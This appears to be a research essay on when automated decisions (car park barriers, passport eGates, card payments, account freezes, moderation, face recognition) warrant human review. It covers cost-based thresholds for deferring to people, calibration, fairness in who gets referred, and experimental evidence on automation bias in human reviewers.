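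A seller may lose a few orders if a listing disappears for a day, but may lose the whole business if the account is suspended. Suspensions are also harder to review. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of its suspension cases. Without the content, the reviewer cannot assess whether the account broke any rule.

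### Passport gates

David Neal, then the UK's chief inspector of borders, described passport gates, or eGates, in *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022). The gate reads the passport and its chip, checks the document, compares the traveller's face with the picture on the chip, looks for attempts to fool the camera and searches government watchlists. It opens if the traveller passes; otherwise it stays shut and an officer takes over.

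The UK had 293 eGates in June 2026, according to a Home Office answer published by UK Parliament (2026). The government's announcement *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates* puts their use only at "millions" of passengers a year. In Australia, according to Australian Border Force figures given in Reynolds's *Opening statement*, 67% of inward air travellers used the country's SmartGates, and more than 22.8 million passengers had arrived by air in the previous financial year. Together these figures suggest about 15 million uses a year. But the Australian National Audit Office's *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements Department of Home Affairs* (2025) found that the department could not give assurance that its SmartGate data were complete and accurate.

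A British eGate can refer a traveller to an officer but cannot refuse her entry. Border Force explains in a letter about the gates that an officer has to check her at a referrals desk, which may delay her. Officers decide whether to refuse entry, and a refusal needs a manager's authorisation. In *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, chief inspector Tuckett (2026) examined 100 refusal files from the first half of 2025 and found the right level of authorisation in every one. Published statistics record 136.6 million arrivals in 2025 and 18,279 people who were refused entry and then departed, although Tuckett considers the underlying refusals data unreliable.

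Referrals are far more common than refusals. Neal found that the Home Office's target was to refer fewer than 8% of eGate users to the desk, which allows up to about 15 referrals on a flight with 200 eGate users. The government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* (2026), lists common causes of referral, including a damaged chip, a changed appearance, a missing digital permission and a fault in the gate. It warns that, in the interest of national security, Border Force may not always explain the reason in detail.

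The face check, like the plate reader, has a threshold. A stricter one admits fewer impostors but sends more genuine travellers to the desk. Neal saw a document predicting that a planned upgrade would wrongly reject fewer than 0.1% of genuine travellers. It gave the false acceptance rate as "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000)", but 0.01% is one in 10,000, so one figure must be wrong. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Neal cited academic research suggesting that such software may reject more people of colour, and a Home Office manager told him that developers had built older versions on less diverse European data.

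Admission by an eGate can also have a legal effect. Under the rules Neal described, visitors of certain nationalities, such as Americans and Japanese, received six months' permission to enter, without the right to work, just by walking through. The gate could not distinguish these visitors from people who needed a different permission from an officer. The current *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* still tells some temporary creative workers to see an officer for a stamp. If one of them uses the gate by mistake, the software may admit her on terms that bar her from doing the job she came for.

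### Faces at doors and in shops

The same guide describes "contactless travel", which lets eligible passengers through eGates at participating airports by comparing their faces, without needing their passports. An earlier three-week trial at Manchester Airport matched British passport holders against government databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*. The head of Border Force said the trial had "considerably reduced" processing times.

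An ordinary eGate compares a face with one picture, the one on the passport chip. An office door that recognises staff has to compare each face with a whole list of pictures, and every extra picture adds another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and the errors are independent, a stranger has about a one in 100 chance of being falsely matched with someone on a list of 1,000 pictures.

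A false match at the office door would let a stranger in, because the list is of people allowed to enter. If a shop instead kept a list of suspected thieves, the same error would keep out an innocent customer. With 2,000 honest customers a day and 1,000 pictures on the list, the shop would get about 20 false matches daily. Even if ten real thieves also came in and the software recognised them all, two-thirds of its matches would be wrong.

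Many shops have open entrances, so software that compares customers' faces with a list can only alert an employee, who decides whether to approach the customer. This is a human-approved decision if the employee looks at both the camera image and the picture on the list, and is free to ignore the alert. If the software controls a locked door, the refusal is fully automated. A customer who is wrongly excluded can shop elsewhere, unless the shop is the only pharmacy in town, but she may have had to leave in front of her neighbours. If the door stays shut, she may not know that a camera compared her face with a list.

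### Comparing the systems

The table describes typical cases. A particular person may fare much better or worse.

| System | Seriousness of a wrongful refusal | Reversibility | Time available to decide | Clarity of the rule | Does the person learn of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park barrier with an allowlist | Low: a delay | High: an attendant raises the arm | Seconds | High: the plate is listed or not | Yes, at once |
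| Card payment | Low, unless there is no other way to pay | High: try again or use another card | Seconds | Low: a fraud score | Yes, but perhaps not the reason |
| Bank account freeze | High | Mixed: the bank can lift it, but missed payments remain | Little before the money leaves, more afterwards | Low: a suspicious pattern | Usually when a payment fails, perhaps without the reason |
| Online credit | Medium to high | Medium: apply elsewhere | Days, if the applicant will wait | Medium: a fixed cut-off on a predicted risk | Yes |
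| Platform moderation | Low for most listings, high for an account someone lives on | High for a post, lower for an account | From minutes to days, depending on the harm | High for exact copies, low where context matters | Yes, in the EU, with reasons |
| Passport eGate | Low: a delay | High: an officer checks the traveller | Seconds, with a queue behind | High for most checks, lower for the face match | Yes, but not always the reason |
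| Face recognition at a door or shop | Low at an office, higher where it implies theft | High if staff are nearby, though embarrassment remains | Seconds | High for the list, lower for the match | Yes at an office door, not always in a shop |

Software declines card payments without a human check mainly because no employee could study a payment while the customer waits at the till. Without software, the bank would have to rely on crude limits or approve nearly everything. The rule for declining a payment is far from clear, but most mistakes do little harm, and the customer can fix them by using a second card.

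Barriers and office doors suit software because the rule is clear and somebody can quickly correct a refusal. The same is true of eGates. Lack of time matters less there than it seems, because officers could check every passport, as they did before the first gates opened in 2008, although the queues would be longer. Parallel Parliament's *Airports* (2026) gives the government's standard for an eGate queue as 25 minutes, and several officers told Neal they could not cope with the passenger numbers without the gates. A shop's watchlist has the same simple form as an allowlist, but a false match is harder to correct once staff have treated a customer as a thief.

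Platforms have more time for many of their decisions, but there are too many for people to make. Spending one minute on each of the nine million automated decisions a day would take about 19,000 people working eight hours without a break. Platforms can also restore most removed posts. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, which the platform can often rewrite if a rule is too vague for software.

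Lenders can automate online credit decisions because they receive applications as standard data and can compare them with the results of earlier loans. A lender also loses little from any one wrongful refusal, since the applicant bears most of the harm. These decisions are less urgent than card payments, and no rule for them is as clear as an allowlist.

A bank needs the speed of software only to impose an account freeze, because software can act before the money leaves and a person usually cannot. Once the account is frozen, the remaining money is safe and the bank has time to review the case, but the customer's losses grow with each day the review takes.

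## When does a human check cost more than it saves?

A human check costs more than it saves when the reviewer's time and the driver's wait cost more than the mistakes the reviewer would prevent. At most barriers the software is nearly certain about most cars, so a reviewer would prevent few mistakes. A check can pay for itself only in doubtful cases. Whether a case is doubtful enough depends on the probability that the driver is entitled to enter, the cost of each kind of mistake and the cost of a review. The prices in the barrier examples are assumptions.

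### Admitting or refusing

Let p be the probability that a driver is entitled to enter. Suppose the software puts p at 0.7 for cars with muddy plates that probably match the allowlist. If the barrier opens for 100 such cars, it admits about 30 drivers who are not entitled. If it stays shut for all of them, it turns away about 70 who are. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost per car over many cars with the same p:

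- Admitting costs (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful admission.
- Refusing costs p × the cost of a wrongful refusal.

Without review, the gate should open whenever admitting has the lower expected cost. Rearranging the two expressions gives the threshold:

p > cost of wrongful admission ÷ (cost of wrongful admission + cost of wrongful refusal)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose instead that a wrongful admission costs £5, because it takes a space somebody else could have used, and a wrongful refusal costs £15, because the driver is late for work. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or 0.25. At p = 0.3 the driver is probably not entitled, but the gate should still open, because admitting costs £3.50 on average and refusing costs £4.50.

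The same reasoning can justify refusing someone who is probably honest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank declining a large card payment. In his illustrative figures, the bank gains $20 if it declines a fraudulent payment and loses $20 if it declines an honest one. It earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest payment and loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent one. On these figures, the bank should decline a $1,000 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only when it is above about 23%.

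Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known set of German credit data listed a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one, although the bank lends no money in either case and its cash flow is the same. A car park operator would make a similar mistake by including a lost £4 fee in the £15 cost of a wrongful refusal and also crediting £4 of income to each rightful admission. Counting the fee twice would lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.21.

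### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the software can refer a car to an attendant, which costs £2 for her time and the driver's wait. If she never makes a mistake, a referral costs £2 whatever the value of p. Referring is cheaper than admitting when 5 × (1 − p) is more than 2, which means p is below 0.60. It is cheaper than refusing when 15 × p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.13. The software should therefore refuse below 0.13, refer between 0.13 and 0.60, and admit above 0.60.

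If the attendant is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the driver is entitled, a referral costs £2 plus a tenth of the cost of the mistake she might make:

2 + 0.1 × (15p + 5(1 − p)) = 2.50 + p

The band shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.42. The table shows the expected cost of each choice at five values of p.

| p | Admit | Refuse | Refer to a perfect reviewer | Refer to one who errs one time in ten | Cheapest choice |
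|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £4.75 | £0.75 | £2.00 | £2.55 | Refuse |
| 0.15 | £4.25 | £2.25 | £2.00 | £2.65 | Refer if the reviewer is perfect, otherwise refuse |
| 0.30 | £3.50 | £4.50 | £2.00 | £2.80 | Refer |
| 0.50 | £2.50 | £7.50 | £2.00 | £3.00 | Refer if the reviewer is perfect, otherwise admit |
| 0.80 | £1.00 | £12.00 | £2.00 | £3.30 | Admit |

A review is most valuable at p = 0.25, where admitting and refusing each cost £3.75. Even a perfect review can't save more than that, so if a review costs £4, the operator should never refer anyone. A review by the attendant who errs one time in ten saves at most £3. If her error rate rose above 23%, even a £2 review would always cost more than it saved.

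The cost of a review also changes during the day. Suppose the £2 consists of £1.50 for the attendant's time and 50p for the driver's. At eight in the morning, delaying five more cars behind adds £2.50, bringing the total to £4.50. The gate should then open for anyone above 0.25 and refuse the rest, although the same cars might be worth checking at noon.

Checking every car, as at the push-button barrier, is far more expensive than checking only the doubtful ones. Suppose 1,000 cars arrive, with p at 0.99 for 950 of them, 0.4 for 30 and 0.05 for 20. If the software decides every case, its mistakes cost £152.50 on average. Reviewing every car would cost £2,000, even with a perfect reviewer. Having that reviewer check only the 30 doubtful cars would cost £60 and prevent £90 of mistakes, saving £30. With the attendant who errs one time in ten, the saving falls to £3. If she checked all 1,000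 cars at the same error rate, she would wrongly refuse about 95 entitled drivers, though a real attendant would probably do better on clean plates.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Engineers have made this calculation since the 1950s. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and gave a weight to each type of error, each rejection and each correct reading. A 1970 paper set out Chow's rule, which says that the machine should reject a case, usually by passing it to a person, if the probability that its best answer is correct is below a threshold.

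*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers, where "rejection" means passing the case to a person. If a rejection costs a fraction c of a mistake, the machine decides when p is above 1 − c or below c, and passes on everything in between. At a barrier where both mistakes cost £10 and a review costs £2, c is 0.2, so the attendant checks the cars with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is more than 0.5, no cases go to review, because a guess costs less on average.

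That band is centred on 0.5, where the software is least certain, while the band of 0.13 to 0.60 is centred lower because the two mistakes have different costs. An operator who referred the most uncertain cars would treat p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 alike. At the £5 and £15 prices, a car at 0.3 merits a review, but a car at 0.7 should be let in without one.

Chow's rule also assigns every rejection the same penalty, regardless of how well the reviewer will handle the case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and software. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train two models together on samples of the expert's past decisions. One model makes predictions, and the other, the rejector, chooses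 whether to use the prediction or defer to the expert.

Suppose two cars arrive, both with p at 0.3. The first has mud on its plate, which the attendant can wipe off, so she will be wrong only 2% of the time. The driver of the second says a colleague promised to add him to the list, but the attendant cannot reach the colleague, so she will be wrong 30% of the time. Referring the first car costs £2.16, less than the £3.50 cost of admitting it. Referring the second costs £4.40, so the software should let it in. Under Chow's rule, both cars would go to the attendant.

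### A hospital entrance and a parking charge

A more serious mistake can weaken the case for a human check. Suppose a wrongful refusal at a hospital entrance costs £1,000 on average, because some drivers are carrying someone who is dangerously ill. For the same reason, waiting for a review costs £10, which is more than the £5 that a wrongful admission still costs.

Opening the gate costs at most £5, even if the driver is certainly not entitled, while referral to a human costs at least £10, so referral is never worthwhile. Opening also costs less than refusing unless the probability that the driver is entitled is below 0.5%. The software should therefore open the gate for almost everyone and refuse the few others without review.

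This result holds only if a wrongful admission costs less than about £10. Above that, referral becomes worthwhile for some drivers. Suppose the entrance leads to the ambulance bay, where a badly parked car might block an emergency, and a wrongful admission costs £200. With a perfect reviewer, the software should then refer every driver whose probability of being entitled to enter is between 0.01 and 0.95. A wrongful refusal still costs £1,000 and a wait still costs £10, so the different result comes from the harm an unentitled car can do once inside. A later section discusses whether it makes sense to price an emergency at all.

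A parking charge is better suited to human review than most admissions to a car park, because no driver waits at the gate while a clerk checks the record. In the earlier illustration, about one flagged overstay in five was a mistake. Suppose a wrongful charge costs the driver £50 in money, time and worry, and dropping a rightful one costs the operator £30. Sending every charge unchecked then costs an average of £10 per flag, and dropping every charge costs £24. If a clerk who errs one time in ten checks each flag for £2, the average cost falls to £5.40, including the check. An operator can therefore have good reason to open the barrier without a human check but require one before sending a charge.

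### Are the probabilities right?

These thresholds only work if the software is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens. Among the cars it gives a probability of 0.7, for example, about 70% of the drivers should be entitled. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks can be accurate while poorly calibrated, and that developers rarely test for it. Suppose the software gives 0.7 to a group of cars when only 40% of their drivers are entitled. Since 0.7 is above the referral band, the gate opens for all of them without the attendant checking any, and each car costs £3 on average when a perfect review would have cost £2.

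The confidence score from a plate reader is not p either, because it does not allow for cloned plates or an out-of-date list.

Well-calibrated software can lose its calibration when the operator moves it to a new site. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the share of positive cases changes. Suppose the operator calibrates the software at a staff car park where 95% of arriving drivers are entitled to park, then installs it at a city-centre site where only half are. If nothing else differs, a driver who scores 0.90 has only a 0.32 probability of being entitled at the new site. The software will let that driver in when it should refer them to the attendant.

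Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimates can upset the rule's balance between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. One common type of classifier tends to give extreme probabilities but to rank cases in the right order. For this type, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by testing it on real cases. A car park operator could not rely on complaints for this and would have to check some of the cars it had let in.

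### Who pays for each mistake

An expected cost adds together money that different people lose. The operator pays the attendant and loses the parking space, while the driver bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal. Suppose the operator counts only £3 of the driver's £15, for handling the complaint. Its threshold for opening the gate rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and a review can now save it at most £1.88, so it never refers anyone for a £2 review. Even with correct arithmetic and perfectly calibrated software, it refuses every car at p = 0.5, at an average total cost of £7.50 per car, when admitting the car would have cost £2.50.

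Lenders are in a similar position. To find this problem, a regulator would need to know how heavily the organisation weighted each kind of mistake and whose losses it counted, which an audit of the system's accuracy alone would not show.

Organisations can also misuse referral to a human. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses the software's uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve. A lender could send such applicants to a manual queue that takes three weeks, and many would give up without receiving a refusal.

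### Mistakes that come together

The attendant's error rate of one in ten is an average, but the value of referral depends on how often she errs on the hard cases the software sends her. If she sees the same blurred photograph as the software, she may misread the same letter. Their mistakes are then correlated, and her check is worth less than her average suggests. The next section covers how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes in practice.

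Double dipping is an extreme case, because a clerk who sees only two genuine photographs will approve the charge every time. If all the wrongful charges in the earlier example came from double dipping, and the clerk also approved all the rightful ones, each flag would cost £12, with £10 for the mistakes and £2 for the check that failed to stop them. The operator would do better to spend the £2 on searching for missing readings.

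Software errors can also be correlated. A tired attendant might misread one plate in the morning and another in the afternoon, but a badly adjusted camera can misread hundreds in a row. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts AI errors, which recur across cases, with the idiosyncratic errors of people. A rule that prices each car separately doesn't account for this. Fifty wrongful refusals spread over a year cost about 50 times £15, but the same 50 in one hour could block the road outside and cost much more.

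### Which cases should a person see?

Recent experiments support referring uncertain cases to a person, but the gain depends heavily on how good the software is. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. They showed participants the AI's probability for each statement and measured how often people were right at each level of probability. People were right more often than the AI alone when it was uncertain, but less often when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much.

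The researchers used these measurements to design five ways of dividing the work, predicted the accuracy of each, and tested them in a second experiment. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment made almost no difference. An earlier experiment on medical diagnosis by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly suggested that, unless people's mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI, rather than to a person with AI assistance.

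The fact-checking AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then used the earlier human data, with no new participants, to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best design still sent a substantial share of cases to people, though a much smaller one than before, and was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate measured only accuracy and left out the cost of each review, which even if small could outweigh so slight a gain.

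A human check can also help more with some questions in a case than with others. Tan and colleagues studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and used AI models to score all ten. They then looked at which aspects a human should also judge to help predict the average score from the paper's reviewers. Their rule gives priority to aspects where the human's view affects the score and the AI cannot already predict that view.

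The predictions were about as accurate with human judgements on three aspects as with all ten. In one comparison, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with three and 0.481 with ten. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the rigour of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance. Asking people to judge the aspects on which they would probably disagree most with the AI worked much worse. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, the disagreement is large, but the operator can subtract two points without asking anyone.

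These results are probably optimistic. A language model extracted the human judgements from finished reviews, which came with the scores that the system had to predict. Nobody asked the reviewers to judge only three aspects. The rule also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that people will judge such aspects. Doing so added one question and barely reduced accuracy.

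Changing which cases people see can also change how well they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three learning-to-defer methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of all cases to a person, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. In further tests, the researchers removed most of one class from the training data. On a set of galaxy images, that class then rose from roughly half of the referrals to about 90% under two of the methods.

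Pesenti and colleagues split 226 people into three groups, and each person sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. People were worse at recognising whichever type was common. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. In airport screening research, by contrast, screeners tend to miss rare objects. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. Their evidence for that explanation is exploratory, and the participants were members of the public who received no feedback.

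If this happens at a barrier, an operator cannot assume that the attendant's error rate stays fixed when it changes the thresholds. A new threshold might send her almost entirely entitled drivers, and she might start to refuse some of them because so many approvals in a row seem wrong. The assumption that people respond to a given case in the same way held up well in the fact-checking experiment, so the effect may depend on the task or on how lopsided the mix becomes. One easy remedy that Pesenti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, is to tell the attendant what mix to expect.

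### Who has to wait?

Uncertain cases often come mostly from particular groups. Sargeant and colleagues explain that past discrimination and thin credit histories can make a lender's predictions more uncertain for some groups. Using the same certainty threshold for everyone will then send members of those groups to manual review more often. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get.

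Referring uncertain cases to a person can also make the automated decisions worse for some groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) tested software that predicted whether people had high or low incomes. When the software left undecided the 20% of cases it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners fell for white men and rose for other groups. The gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than when the software decided every case. If a lender used such predictions, its automated decisions would be more accurate overall but would wrongly refuse a larger share of qualified black women.

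Lenders and colleagues propose a different way to choose cases for review. Their system looks for groups that the software seems to treat unfavourably, then compares each person in those groups with the ten most similar people in a favoured group, here white men. If far more of the similar white men have high incomes, the system sends the prediction to a person, even if the software was confident. If the prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without a review. The system halved the gap to 20 points, with accuracy at 80%. The improvement was smaller on data about reoffending. The study measured only the decisions left to the software, so it does not show whether people would have judged the referred cases more fairly.

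Some unequal referral comes from poor calibration, which an operator can correct. Suppose the software gives 200 cars a probability of 0.4, and 80 of the drivers are entitled, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But 40 of the cars have foreign plates, which the software reads badly, and 36 of those drivers are entitled, a probability of 0.9. Of the other 160 drivers, only 44 are entitled, a probability of about 0.28. With a perfect reviewer at £2 a car, the operator should admit the foreign-plated cars at once and refer the rest. If it relies on the 0.4 average, it refers all 200, which costs an extra £60 and makes 40 mostly entitled drivers wait.

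Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A claimant would have to show that this neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation could still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but the defence is weaker if a less harmful alternative was available, such as recalibrating the software or setting different thresholds for different groups. Their legal analysis covers two hypothetical uses, in lending and sentencing, where a person makes every decision and the software withholds its uncertain predictions.

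They prefer to show the person deciding every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, so that nobody goes through a separate process. They accept that this may not improve decisions, since a loan officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse. It would also do little for a driver at a barrier, because her disadvantage is having to wait. She needs a camera that can read her plate, or a threshold that allows for the camera often failing to read it.

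## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in experiments they often miss many and also overrule correct outputs. People who see a machine's answer usually do better than they would alone if the answer is right, and worse if it is wrong. Adding a reviewer always adds time but may not make the decision more accurate.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

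Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An attendant at the push-button barrier makes an error of commission if she presses the button because the screen displays "admit", even though the photograph shows a different plate. She makes an error of omission if the screen gives no warning and she misses a problem she would have noticed without the screen.

Rare mistakes are hard to watch for. Suppose the software misjudges one car in 500 and the attendant handles 400 cars in a shift. On about 45% of her shifts, she could approve every decision without letting a mistake through. Her skills may also fade. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to today's AI.

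When drivers are queuing, the attendant has only seconds for each car, and her screen may not show the evidence she needs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. The software's explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. People are also more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own.

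Overruling the software can also be a personal risk. If the attendant follows the screen and admits the wrong car, she can blame the software, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the mistake is hers. Agreeing is therefore safer for her unless her manager treats both mistakes alike.

Telling reviewers that they are accountable may not be enough. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

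### Overruling the software when it is right

A reviewer who distrusts the software can do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. Suppose the software is wrong about 20 cars in 1,000, and the attendant checks all 1,000. She catches 12 of the 20 mistakes, but she also overrules the software on 3% of the 980 cars it got right, which is about 29. That leaves 37 mistakes, the eight she missed plus the 29 she added, compared with 20 if the software had decided alone.

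To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to overrule fewer than 12 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1.2%. The better the software, the lower this limit. The two rates need to be measured separately, because instructions that improve one may worsen the other. If her manager tells her to be more sceptical, she will probably catch more mistakes but also turn away more drivers who are entitled to enter.

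### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, respond when they passed certain points on a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that told them when to act. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

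Over 100 events, an automated aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

The aid still helped overall. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, gives averages of 88.7 correct responses with the aid and 83.7 without it. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five, although students might have become more wary of it by then.

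On average, students thought the aid flagged about 81% of events, when it flagged 94%. They followed its instructions despite underrating it, so too much faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Students who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or putting the word "Verify" on the screen, made no significant difference either. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unflagged events. A car park operator that only adds a second clerk or an on-screen reminder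 might therefore gain very little.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them shut down an engine in a simulator in response to a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Risk scores before trial

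Courts in the United States use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a similar score from the records of real defendants. They asked 554 online participants to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again. Each participant read 25 short profiles, and one of the two groups also saw each defendant's risk score.

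Participants earned more for better predictions. The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, which was 1 for a violation and 0 for none. A prediction of 30% therefore scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if he did not. The table also shows false positives, which are compliant defendants wrongly predicted to be likely violators.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
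|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

These results favour giving the score to courts that now rely on people alone. But predictions were worse when a reviewer was added than when the score was used alone, and only 24% of the participants who saw the score did better than it did.

Participants could not tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. They also used the score differently for black and white defendants. They predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of cases with a black defendant and 22% with a white one. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, it influenced predictions about black defendants more than predictions about white defendants.

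In a second experiment, Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting such predictions (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). They found that some improved performance, but that under every condition people misjudged the accuracy of the predictions and failed to adjust how much they relied on them.

The participants in *Disparate Interactions* were not judges, who have more experience and see more of each case. But judges do overrule risk scores. Kentucky has required its courts to use one in pretrial decisions since 2011. Green and Chen cite an analysis of the change, which found that the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges often disagreed with the score, but these figures can't be used to determine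 who was right.

### Does newer research agree?

Newer studies mostly confirm that wrong outputs mislead people, but their estimates of how often vary. Some of the most striking results come from medicine and predate current AI. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

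The researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that failed so often. But users of a more accurate tool would not necessarily be better at spotting the remaining errors, because they would have less reason to check.

In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained only a small part of its potential benefit. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence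 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Two 2026 studies differ widely on how easily AI misleads people. One of them, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), includes an experiment with 812 people. The share of questions answered correctly was about 18 percentage points lower among those with access to AI advice, and raising the stakes made no significant difference. A drop that large suggests that much of the advice was wrong, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of advice from a good system. The experiment also suggests that high stakes alone will not make a reviewer resist a bad recommendation.

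*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public to identify aircraft, with suggestions from an AI or other adviser. It counted following wrong advice (automation bias) separately from rejecting right advice. The rate of automation bias was below 10% in both samples, far lower than the 65% in the flight simulator. Participants could compare each aircraft with a guide, which may have made checking easier, but the simulator's gauges were also reliable and in plain view. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what kept the rate low.

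### When people and software do better together

Reviewers can do better work with AI that helps them find the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether a case met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give against someone who has not responded to a claim. In 204 paired comparisons, reviews with an AI assistant that cited supporting passages were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviews without it. Reviewers with the assistant were better at both rejecting bad requests and accepting good ones.

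A parking clerk could use the same kind of help. She can quickly check a finding of "overstay" if the software also shows her the two photographs, any partial readings of similar plates and the car's recent visits. Without these, she has to take the finding on trust. However, the default judgment results compare people with and without help, so they do not show that the reviewers did better than the assistant would have done alone.

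A reviewer's experience affects both how much software helps and how much it misleads. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced doctors but not by specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most. Junior reviewers may have the most to gain from good software, but they are the least able to catch bad outputs, which is a problem for employers who rely on them to do so.

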